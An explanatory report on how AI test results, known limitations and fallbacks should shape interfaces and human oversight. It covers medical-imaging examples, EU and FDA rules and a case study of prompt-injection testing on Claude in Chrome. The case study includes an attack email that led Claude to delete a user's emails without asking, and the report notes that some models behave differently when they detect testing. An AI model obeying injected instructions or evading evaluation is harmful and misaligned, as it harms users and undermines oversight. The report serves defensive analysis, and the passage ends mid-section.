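# How AI test results, known limits and fallbacks should shape user interfaces and human oversight

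## What testing shows about an AI system and who needs to know it

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release and keep collecting data once they are in use. The results form a record of what a system does well, where it fails, how well it withstands attacks and what happens when it cannot do the task. Organisations can use that record to decide what appears on screen, what people may do with the system, and what its supervisors can see and change. Often the record is not used this way because it stays with the engineers.

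In an invented case, a company sells hospitals a tool that reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs. Before release, its engineers ran the tool on 500 X-rays of patients who had the condition. It flagged 360 of the 400 images from fixed machines in X-ray departments, but only 60 of the 100 from portable machines at the bedside. The engineers put both figures in their test report. A year later, a junior doctor on a night shift opens a bedside image, reads "no finding" on the screen and moves on to the next patient. The screen presents results the same way for every image, so she has no way of knowing that the tool misses four in ten collapsed lungs on bedside images.

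### Who is involved

Four roles matter here:

- the user works with the system's output or gives it tasks (the doctor);
- the operator watches the running system and can correct, override or stop it (perhaps a senior radiologist who sees the tool's results from all wards and can switch it off);
- the provider is the organisation that builds the system (the company);
- the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use (the hospital).

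One person may be both user and operator, as the doctor would be in a small clinic with no one else to watch the tool. The legal terms differ slightly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. A "deployer" can be a single person, unless they use the system for private, non-professional purposes.

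These people need different parts of the record. The doctor needs to know whether the tool works well on the kind of image in front of her. The radiologist needs to see whether results are getting worse across the hospital. Hospital managers need the figure for portable machines before they buy, because they choose which wards get the tool and who reads the images there. The company has the test results but learns little about what happens on the wards unless the hospital reports back.

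### Accuracy tests

An accuracy test compares a system's answers with answers that experts have established, on cases that the developers kept out of training. Two numbers sum up the result for a tool that raises alarms: sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, and the false alarm rate, the share of healthy cases it flags. Sensitivity was 90% for the fixed-machine images above. If the tool also flagged 50 of 1,000 X-rays of healthy lungs, its false alarm rate would be 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a tool that flagged every image would have perfect sensitivity. Engineers can usually improve one number but worsen the other by moving the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm.

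An average also depends on the mix of cases tested. The tool found 420 collapsed lungs across all 500 images, so the company could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 84%. But the hospital should expect 66% on a ward where four in five such images come from portable machines.

When the condition is rare, most alarms can be false even with a good tool. Suppose that 10,000 patients have X-rays on fixed machines and 1 in 100 has a collapsed lung. The tool finds 90 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which makes 495 false alarms. Of 585 alarms in total, only 90 are real, or about 15%. In general:

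share of alarms that are real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and p the share of patients who have the condition. In an emergency department where 1 patient in 10 has a collapsed lung, the same tool's alarms are real 67% of the time. Where the figure is 1 in 1,000, they are real less than 2% of the time. So the company cannot print one figure for "how far to trust an alarm" that holds for every customer. It needs to know how common the condition is in each place, and the hospital is better placed to find that out.

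Many systems also attach a confidence figure to each answer. Calibration is how closely that figure matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. If the tool reports 80% confidence on 200 images, it is well calibrated at that level if 160 of those answers are right, and overconfident if only 130 are. A tool can be well calibrated overall but not for each type of image. The 160 right answers could consist of 132 out of 150 on fixed-machine images (88%) and 28 out of 50 on portable ones (56%), and the doctor would see "80%" beside both. A well-calibrated tool can also be useless. If 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, software that printed "1% risk" on every X-ray would be perfectly calibrated but would not help doctors tell which patients have one.

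Scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, do not reliably carry over to real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives some of the reasons. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so an assistant that handles a request correctly nine times in ten will usually pass a test that tries the request once. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave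 differently in real use.

### Known limitations

A known limitation is a condition in which testing or use has shown that the system fails more often or more harmfully. Engineers usually find one by splitting the test results by factors such as machine type, patient age, language or time of day. The portable-machine figure describes a known limitation, and it is more useful to the doctor than the 84% average because it concerns something she can recognise in the image.

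With 100 portable images in the test, the measured sensitivity of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 50% to 70%. Smaller groups give wider ranges, and the conditions people worry about most are often those with the fewest test cases.

A list of known limitations is also never complete. Engineers can only split results by features they thought to record, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more broadly that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. If the company's list doesn't mention patients with metal implants, the tool may handle them well or nobody may have checked, and a good list makes clear which is true.

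### Security tests

In a security test, people try to make the system do something it should not. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that made the system do what the attacker wanted. For example, testers might try prompt injection on an assistant that reads a person's email and can send replies. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. The testers plant 200 messages, each with a hidden instruction to forward private files to a stranger. If the assistant obeys 6 of them, the attack success rate is 3%.

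A 3% error rate may be tolerable in an ordinary accuracy test, but a 3% attack success rate is more serious because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower if the attacker repeats an attack that does not work, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

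Even if none of the 200 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result gives no estimate for attacks the testers did not think of.

### Monitoring signals

A monitoring signal is a measurement from the running system, such as its error rate, the rate at which people override it, or the rate at which it passes cases to a person. It is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that comes from the system's actual users and surroundings. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, according to what it checks:

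- whether the system still works as intended;
- whether the service runs consistently;
- whether people find the system transparent and of high quality;
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse;
- whether it complies with the rules;
- what its effects are on people at large.

Signals like these are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If doctors dismissed 4% of the tool's alarms in March and 9% in June, the cause could be new X-ray machines, a change in the patients, an update to the tool, or a new group of more sceptical doctors. A low, steady rate could mean either that the alarms are good or that the doctors have stopped checking them.

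Missed cases are harder still to count, because nobody knows about them at the time. In the example of 10,000 patients, the tool raises no alarm on 9,415 images, and 10 of those show a collapsed lung. If a radiologist rereads 500 of the unflagged images at random, she will more likely than not find no misses. The hospital would need to check a much larger sample or follow up the patients who later fell ill.

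Monitoring methods are also at an early stage. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but little established practice or shared terminology for it.

### Operating conditions, fallbacks and safe states

Test results hold for the conditions of the test. A system's operating conditions are the inputs, places and tasks for which the provider validated it. Its validated behaviour is what the provider has shown it to do under those conditions, on stated tests. In driving, engineers call the operating conditions the operational design domain, which might be motorways in daylight and dry weather. For the X-ray tool, the operating conditions might be images of adults from either type of machine. The weakness on portable images would then fall within them, and the company has measured and accepted it.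 An X-ray of a baby would fall outside them, and the company has no failure rate for such images.

A fallback is what happens when the system cannot do the task or is not allowed to. A simpler method, another model or a person may take over, or the system may stop. A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing further harm; in driving, this is called a minimal risk condition. Stopping does not always put the system in a safe state. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane is not in one, though a car stopped on the hard shoulder usually is.

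The X-ray tool could fall back by showing no result and putting the image in the radiologist's queue. This works only while a radiologist is on duty. At three in the morning there may be none, and the image would wait unread. Fallbacks can also fail, and both the doctor and the hospital need the test record to include how often they do.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. The European Commission lists these duties as risk assessment and mitigation (Article 9), data quality, logging, documentation, clear information for the deployer (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). After release, providers must monitor their systems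 (Article 72), deployers must ensure human oversight, and both must report serious incidents. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority (Bauer, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

The core of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new start dates are:

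- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reported in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in autumn 2026.

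The X-ray tool would most likely fall under the later date. If the company puts the first unit on the market before August 2028 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some years, then, the AI Act alone may not oblige the company to tell anyone about the portable machines, though other law or the hospital's contract might.

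### Three views of where a limit belongs

Suppose the company wants to act on the 60% figure anyway. One view is that it should tell people, because a doctor who knows about the weakness can look harder at a bedside image or ask a colleague. Others would rely on a human overseer who watches for trouble and has the authority to override the tool or take it off the ward. A third view is that the company should build the limit into the tool, so that it declines bedside images or sends them to a radiologist even if the doctor never read about the weakness or has forgotten it.

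## How a test finding becomes a design requirement

A design requirement states what the product must do, precisely enough for someone to check. For example, if a tool finds 78% of cases on portable scans in testing, the requirement could be that it shows no result for a portable scan and sends the scan to a radiologist. People who hold any of the three views need a way to turn findings into requirements, and they can largely agree on the steps, but they disagree about which control to choose when several would work.

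### Six questions about each finding

The team that builds the system, ideally together with people who will use it, can ask:

- **In which conditions does the failure occur?** The answer should be something that a person or the software can recognise, such as a machine type or a language. "Difficult images" is too vague to act on.
- **How often does it happen?** This takes two numbers: how often the condition arises in real use, and how often the system fails when it does.
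- **How bad is the result?** The team should consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one.
- **Can the running system detect it?** Detecting a condition is easier than detecting an error. Software can read from an image file that a portable machine took the picture, but it cannot tell which of its own answers on such pictures are wrong.
- **Could a person notice it in time?** A reader will spot a garbled sentence in a translated letter. Someone who doesn't know the original language will not spot a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.
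- **Can the harm be undone?** A user can correct a draft email, but cannot recall it once a stranger has read it.

The team can estimate how many ordinary errors to expect by multiplying the number of cases, the share in which the tested condition arises and the failure rate under that condition. Because attackers can repeat an attack at will, the team should give the measured rate of successful attacks less weight than the severity of the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

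### Which control fits which answers

A control is anything an organisation adds to a system to reduce the harm from a failure. The answers to the six questions help the organisation choose one of five kinds.

| Control | When it fits | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can recognise the condition, the software cannot, and mistakes are easy to correct | A transcription tool confuses speakers with similar voices, and the provider says so on the set-up page |
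| Live warning | The software can detect the condition, and the user can check the output before it causes harm | The transcription tool marks passages where the recording is noisy |
| Referral | The software can detect the condition, the user is unlikely to spot an error, and someone else would do the task better | A benefits office sends claims with handwritten evidence to a caseworker |
| Restriction | The harm is serious or permanent, and nobody is likely to catch the error in time | An email assistant can archive messages but cannot delete them |
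| Stop | The failure could affect everything the system does, and stopping leaves it in a safe state | A warehouse robot halts when its distance sensor fails |

Safety engineers traditionally rank controls by preference, but the answers often rule some of them out before the ranking matters. A live warning works only if the software can detect the condition that should trigger it. Referral works only if a person has time for the case and handles that specific kind of case better than the system does.

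Sometimes neither the software nor the user can recognise the condition that makes a tool fail. Suppose a tool fails when the patient moves slightly during a scan, and nothing in the image shows the movement. A notice about movement would not help. The team could look for a broader condition that the software can detect, such as scans from portable machines, where patients move more often. The control would also apply to many good images, and the team has to decide whether that is acceptable. If no such condition exists, the provider must either accept the risk on every scan or keep the tool out of that use.

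One finding can also lead to more than one requirement. A hospital manager choosing a product may need a notice about a weakness even if the product refers every affected case to a radiologist.

### A worked example

A second hypothetical tool reads scans for signs of a disease. The hospital uses it to save time, so no radiologist reads a scan in full when the tool reports no finding. Of 10,000 scans, 200 show the disease. The tool's sensitivity is 95%, so it finds 190 of these cases and misses 10.

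One scan in five comes from a portable machine, and the disease is equally common on those scans. That makes 2,000 portable scans, 40 of which show the disease. Sensitivity on them is only 78%, so the expected number of misses is:

40 × (1 − 0.78) = 8.8, or about 9

Only about 1 of the 10 misses falls among the other 8,000 scans, where sensitivity is above 99%.

The team can now answer the six questions. The failure occurs on portable scans and affects about 9 in every 10,000 scans of all kinds. It delays treatment, and the harm may be permanent if the disease progresses in the meantime. The software can read the machine type from the image file. A doctor who sees only the words "no finding" could not notice the error.

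The company's first option is a general accuracy notice: "This tool detects 95% of cases." The notice is true and adds no reading time. But a doctor cannot tell from it which scans need a second look, and the figure is too high for portable scans. If she read every scan herself, it would take about 333 hours at two minutes per scan, and the tool would no longer save time.

A flag on portable scans is more useful because it appears where the failures are. But the hospital would see more than 200 flagged scans for every case the tool missed, so a doctor who carefully rereads the first 50 will probably find nothing the tool overlooked. The benefit therefore depends on how many flagged scans doctors keep reading carefully, which the company does not control.

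The third option is to send all 2,000 portable scans to ordinary reading. At two minutes each, this takes 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. The hospital keeps four-fifths of the time the tool saved, and nobody has to remember the weakness.

Radiologists also miss cases. The comparison below assumes that they find 90% of cases on portable scans, including 90% of those the tool misses. The second 90% is probably too high, since cases the tool misses may be hard for a person too.

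| Option | Extra reading time | Missed cases out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| General notice, and nobody changes what they do | None | 10 |
| Flag, and doctors reread half of the flagged scans | 33 hours | About 6 |
| Referral, with the tool's results withheld | 67 hours | About 5 |
| Referral, with the tool's alarms kept as a second check | 67 hours | About 2 |

If the radiologists found only 70% of cases on portable scans, they would miss 12 of the 40, and withholding the tool's results would leave patients worse off than before. So the company or the hospital should measure how well radiologists read portable scans before choosing referral. Keeping the alarms has almost no downside and protects against that harm, as long as radiologists still read the scans without alarms.

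If the 78% comes from only 100 portable scans with the disease, the true figure could be from about 69% to 85%, which would mean 6 to 12 misses. Even 85% is far below the result on other scans, so the company does not need a larger test before it acts. The hospital would have to redo the calculation if it bought many more portable machines.

### Tracing each requirement to its finding

Suppose the company chooses referral with alarms kept. Its engineers should record the requirement alongside the reason for it and the evidence that it works:

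- **Finding:** sensitivity of 78% on portable scans, in version 2.1 of the tool.
- **Requirement:** the tool never shows "no finding" for a portable scan. It places the scan in the radiologists' queue within one minute and treats a scan with no machine label as portable.
- **Software test:** engineers run 500 stored scans through the tool, including 50 with the label removed, and check that every portable or unlabelled scan reaches the queue.
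- **User test:** radiologists work through a realistic queue, and ward doctors show that they understand a scan in the queue has no result yet.
- **Remaining risk:** radiologists will miss some cases, and scans may wait at night.

The wording matters because, without the part about missing labels, a programmer might reasonably treat an unlabelled scan as an ordinary one. The control would then fail without anyone noticing.

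The record also helps when something changes. If version 3 reaches 97% on portable scans, the team can find the requirement that was based on the old figure and reconsider it. Without the record, a later designer may remove a warning because nobody remembers what it was for, or keep one that is no longer true.

### Testing the requirement with users

The engineers' software test shows whether the product meets the requirement, but not whether people understand the result or act on it. For medical devices, the international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out how manufacturers should design and test user interfaces for safe use. The standard distinguishes formative from summative evaluation.

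Manufacturers carry out formative evaluation during design to find problems while they can still fix them. Each round needs few people, and manufacturers learn most when the design fails. Suppose the company had chosen the flag and shown an early version to six doctors. Four read the label "Portable" as a remark about the equipment and moved on. The company could change the label to "The tool misses about 1 in 5 cases on portable scans. Read this image yourself" and test it with other doctors.

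Summative evaluation tests the finished interface to produce evidence that people can use the product safely. The manufacturer identifies the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm and has typical users work through them without help. To test the flag, 15 doctors might each read 20 scans, two of which are portable scans with disease that the tool missed. The manufacturer should decide beforehand what counts as success. "The doctor opened the full image and reported the disease" is a better measure than "the doctor said the flag was clear".

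A good result in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 15 doctors respond correctly, the true share who would ignore the flag could be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The doctors also know someone is watching them, and they see a missed case on one scan in ten, compared with fewer than one in a thousand on the ward. A summative test can show that doctors misread a flag, but it cannot easily show that they stop reading it after three months.

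The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. It has authorised about 1,450 that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's main advice on what companies should submit for such devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft labelled "Not for implementation". Its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), the draft covers the user interface as well as risk over the whole life of the product.

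The FDA had placed the AI guidance, along with guidance on the human-factors information companies should submit, in the lower of its two priority groups for completion in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved the AI guidance to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but the final version may differ.

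In August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The centre suggests rating each function by how far it acts on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. This overlaps with the questions above about severity and whether a person could step in. The discussion paper does not commit the agency to any approach.

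### Looking for failures before there is a system to test

User tests come late, when changes are expensive. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose that engineers examine how people and an AI system will work together while the system is still a design. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the task, with separate lanes for what the person does and what the machine does.
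2. Mark each point where information passes from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list covers both the person and the machine. Engineers ask whether someone might ignore the output or use it for a purpose the designer did not intend. They ask how often the output is acceptable, whether errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also ask how much a small change in the input alters the output, how the system reports its confidence, and how it behaves near the edge of its operating conditions.

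Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for air traffic controllers, which recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. They identify three possible failures when the controller reads the recommendation: the recommended order keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

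They then trace the unclear recommendation back to its possible causes and forward to its possible effects. It might come from unusual data near the edge of the operating conditions, or from a system that reacts strongly to small changes. The controller might respond by ignoring the assistant from then on, or by following it without understanding it. Different remedies address different parts of this chain. Designers could allow a safety margin around the expected operating conditions, or the airport could watch for controllers who accept or reject recommendations in unusual patterns. A warning at the edge of the operating conditions is another option, though that edge may be hard for the system to detect.

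Before anyone has written code, the method can give a team a list of conditions to test. The team still has to measure how often each failure happens. The air traffic example only illustrates the method, so it does not establish that engineers who use it find more problems than those who don't.

### A real case: Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic released a pilot of Claude for Chrome, now Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers. The browser extension lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Prompt injection is a serious risk for such a product because any page or email it reads may contain an attacker's instructions.

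Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes testing before the pilot, which used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

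Anthropic released the pilot with several controls:

- users chose which websites Claude could access;
- Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions, such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data;
- Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites altogether.

These choices fit the six questions fairly well. A user cannot see an instruction hidden in a page, the software can detect only some attacks, and nobody can take back leaked data. These limits point towards restrictions and a check before any action that is hard to reverse.

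However, Anthropic ran all its tests in an "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked users for few confirmations. The 11.2% therefore measures the performance of the model and its automatic safeguards, but not how many of the remaining attacks users would have caught if Claude had asked them to confirm an action.

The software developer Simon Willison doubted that they would catch enough. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and said it was unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks, though he credited Anthropic for being open about them. His point about users is particularly strong for website permissions, because the harmful text in the deletion attack arrived in the user's own inbox, which most people would have put on their list of trusted sites.

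Anthropic has since reported much lower attack success rates and asked users for fewer approvals. In November 2025 it reported a rate of 1.4% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. That month it also began letting users approve a whole plan once, according to its *Claude in Chrome release notes*. In 2026 it introduced an "Automatically approve" mode, in which software checks each action before Claude takes it and blocks anything unsafe. This mode is now the default in the extension's side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08%.

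| When | What the test used | Success rate with safeguards | What users approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2% | High-risk actions |
| November 2025 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | A whole plan, if they chose to |
| 2026, general release | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% (newest models) | Only what the automatic check referred to them |
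| 2026, safety page | A combination of known effective attacks | Under 0.08% | Only what the automatic check referred to them |

All these figures are Anthropic's own. They come from different tests, so dividing 11.2 by 0.08 does not show that the extension became 140 times safer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* shows how much the choice of test matters. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 1.4% of the time on that month's test and 16.7% of the time on the newer, harder one.

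The harder test also gives the best evidence of progress, because Anthropic ran old and new models on it. With current safeguards, none of its attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. So the extension probably resists known attacks far better than it did, though even a 0.08% success rate would mean 800 successes in every million attacks of the kind tested.

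The looser default kept some limits. If the automatic check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about each step, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Claude also needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information in every mode. Anthropic's pages conflict on purchases. The permissions guide lists them as prohibited, but *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks first.

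Of the two main changes, the automatic check answers part of Willison's objection because it relies less on users' judgement, but it falls short of the complete reliability he wanted. The other change replaces Anthropic's block on financial sites with a request for permission, which leaves users with a decision he thinks they cannot make well. The safety page still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. It gives no separate test result for financial sites, so outsiders cannot trace the removal of the block to a finding.

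## The case for telling people the system's limits

People who use an AI system have to decide, case by case, whether to rely on its output. Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can do this well without knowing where the system fails. They also argue that people have a right to know about a risk before they take it.

### Why people need to know

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. The tool for collapsed lungs found 90% of cases on images from fixed machines but 60% on images from portable ones. Suppose that a doctor reading alone would find 75% on either kind. Of 500 patients with a collapsed lung, 100 have their X-ray taken at the bedside with a portable machine. The number of cases she finds depends on how she uses the tool:

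- if she ignores it, she finds 375;
- if she always follows it, she finds 420;
- if she follows it on fixed-machine images and reads the portable ones herself, she finds 435.

She can choose the third approach only if someone has told her about the difference. The calculation also assumes that she acts on what she was told. Researchers have tested that assumption in separate experiments.

A doctor can also combine a known limitation with facts that the software does not have. When the tool raises no alarm, she wants to know how likely it is that this patient has a collapsed lung anyway:

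chance of a missed case = ((1 − s) × p) / ((1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and p the chance that the patient had the condition before anyone looked at the image. If the false alarm rate is 5% on both kinds of machine, a patient with a 1 in 100 chance beforehand still has a chance of about 1 in 240 after a portable image raises no alarm. For a breathless patient with a chest injury, whose chance beforehand was 1 in 3, it is about 1 in 6. On a fixed machine, that patient's chance would be 1 in 20. The tool's only input is the image, so it cannot account for the difference in the patients' chances beforehand.

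The argument from rights is strongest when the user is the one who would be harmed. Someone might let an AI agent book restaurants despite a small risk of attack, but keep it away from their medical records. A provider that makes one choice for everybody cannot suit both people who accept that risk and people who don't. The argument is weaker for the X-ray tool, because the patient bears the risk but does not see the screen.

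### Model cards and system cards

The most general form of disclosure is a document about the whole model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short one with each model, covering its intended uses, the uses they advise against, the training and test data, the results and any caveats.

They also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups and combinations of groups. One of their examples was software that detects smiles in photographs, with results split by age, gender and both together. The combined split matters because software can do reasonably well for women and for older people but badly for older women.

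AI companies now also publish system cards, which cover both a model and the safeguards around it and can run to more than 100 pages for the most capable models. Researchers and large buyers can use this detail, but a doctor on a night shift will not search it for one sentence. The developer of a general model cannot know how it will perform in every product that other companies build on it, so those companies have to run their own tests and write more specific documentation.

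### Instructions for use under Article 13

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use, from December 2027 at the earliest. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand it. The instructions must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
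- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that testing supports, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, how the system can help explain its output, and what deployers need to know to interpret that output;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people;
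- when appropriate, what input data the system needs, and relevant facts about the training and test data;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, when it first showed that the system complied with the Act;
- the human oversight measures;
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

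The requirement covers the figure for portable machines, because the type of machine is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. A company that printed only the 84% average would not meet the requirement.

However, Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. The hospital would receive the figure, perhaps in a long manual, and would still have to get it to the doctor. Making the information "complete" also makes it harder to keep "concise", and a provider that worries about being sued will probably favour completeness.

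### Medical labels

Sendak and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for doctors and nurses, with sections on what a model does, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. Their example was a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One warning is that the developers had not trained or evaluated the model on patients in intensive care, so staff should not use it there without further evaluation. A "discontinue use if" entry lists concerns from clinical staff and large changes in the data.

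The US Department of Health and Human Services runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, the programme has required developers to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with that software. These are plain-language facts about the tool, including its purpose, test results, known limitations and the settings where people should not use it.

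In December 2025, the department proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules, so hospitals that want the information should ask for it in their contracts.

A separate US law gives some developers another reason to disclose. Certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from medical device regulation if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray tool would not qualify.

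### Feature labels: OpenAI's "Elevated Risk"

A feature label is even more specific, because it appears where someone decides whether to turn on one function. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced such a label, along with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts or turns off risky features.

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of existing functions, such as network access, in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and its coding assistant, Codex. Its main concern is prompt injection. OpenAI's products already included guidance about such functions, but the wording varied. Users now see the same label on all of them.

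In Codex, developers can allow the assistant to go online, for example to look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label and explains:

- what changes when the developer turns on access;
- what risks this may introduce;
- when such access is appropriate.

On the same screen, the developer can limit which websites Codex may reach and which types of web request it may send. This is good design because a developer who takes the warning seriously can reduce the risk immediately without giving up web access.

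OpenAI clearly states the argument from rights. It accepts that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some network risks, but says that some users may be comfortable with those risks and that users should be able to decide whether and how to use the features.

The company will remove the label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It will also keep changing which features carry the label as risks change. A rule for removing the label is useful because people learn to ignore warnings that stay up after the risk has gone.

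But the rule includes no number or specific test, and OpenAI does not promise to publish its evidence. If a label disappears, a user cannot tell whether attacks now fail more often or OpenAI has become willing to accept more risk. Users also cannot judge from the word "elevated" how large the risk is.

A stricter rule could require outside testers to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, and require the company to restore the label if the rate rises again. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, the testers would need to run about 3,000 attacks and have none succeed.

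### Confidence shown with each answer

Microsoft advises designers to help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes, and to make it easy to recover from them. The most specific disclosures are about a single answer, such as a confidence figure shown beside it. This figure can help users understand how often the system may be wrong, but only if it is accurate for the kind of case on the screen.

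When the X-ray tool reported "80%" confidence on portable images, it was right much less often than that. The company could replace this figure with the tool's record on similar images: "At this confidence level, the tool was right on 28 of 50 portable images." The doctor would then see both the lower rate and how few images it is based on.

In some cases, the software should not show a confidence figure. It may calculate 95% confidence for a baby's X-ray, but "Not tested on children" would be more honest, and the software can show that message whenever the patient's age is in the file.

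### Wording one finding for three readers

Suppose that the X-ray company's manual contains this sentence, and that everyone at the hospital gets the same version:

"Performance may vary with image acquisition conditions. Always use clinical judgement."

The sentence is true, but readers can't tell from it which conditions matter, how much worse the tool gets or what to do about it. The hospital manager who buys the tool, the radiologist who oversees it and the doctor who uses it also need different wording, because they make different decisions.

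| Reader | Decision | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether to buy the tool, and for which wards | "In our tests, version 1.0 found 90% of collapsed lungs on fixed-machine images (360 of 400) and 60% on portable-machine images (60 of 100; likely range 50% to 70%). On wards that mainly use portable machines, plan for a radiologist to read every image." |
| Operator | Whether to keep the tool running | "Expect version 1.0 to miss about 4 in 10 collapsed lungs on portable images. Each month, check the last 50 confirmed cases. If the tool found fewer than 25, switch it off for portable images under Settings > Wards." |
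| User | What to do about this image | "Not flagged. The tool misses about 4 in 10 collapsed lungs on portable images like this one. Read the image yourself or call the on-call radiologist." |

The buyer needs the number of cases behind each percentage, because a small test is a reason to ask for more evidence before signing. The operator needs a threshold for switching the tool off and the authority to do so. If the radiologist switches it off when it finds fewer than 25 of 50 cases, a tool that still finds 60% would be switched off by chance only about 6% of the time.

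The user's version is the shortest, and it gives her something she can do at once. "Not flagged" replaces "no finding", which sounds as if someone has checked the lungs and found them healthy. The message specifies "collapsed lungs" because a doctor who saw only "misses 4 in 10" might think this patient had a 40% chance of a collapsed lung, when the chance could be 1 in 240. The company should test for that misunderstanding before release.

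### Do notices shift blame to the user?

Critics object that organisations use warnings to shift the consequences of failures onto users. US banks provided an example in late 2026, after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act on a customer's behalf.

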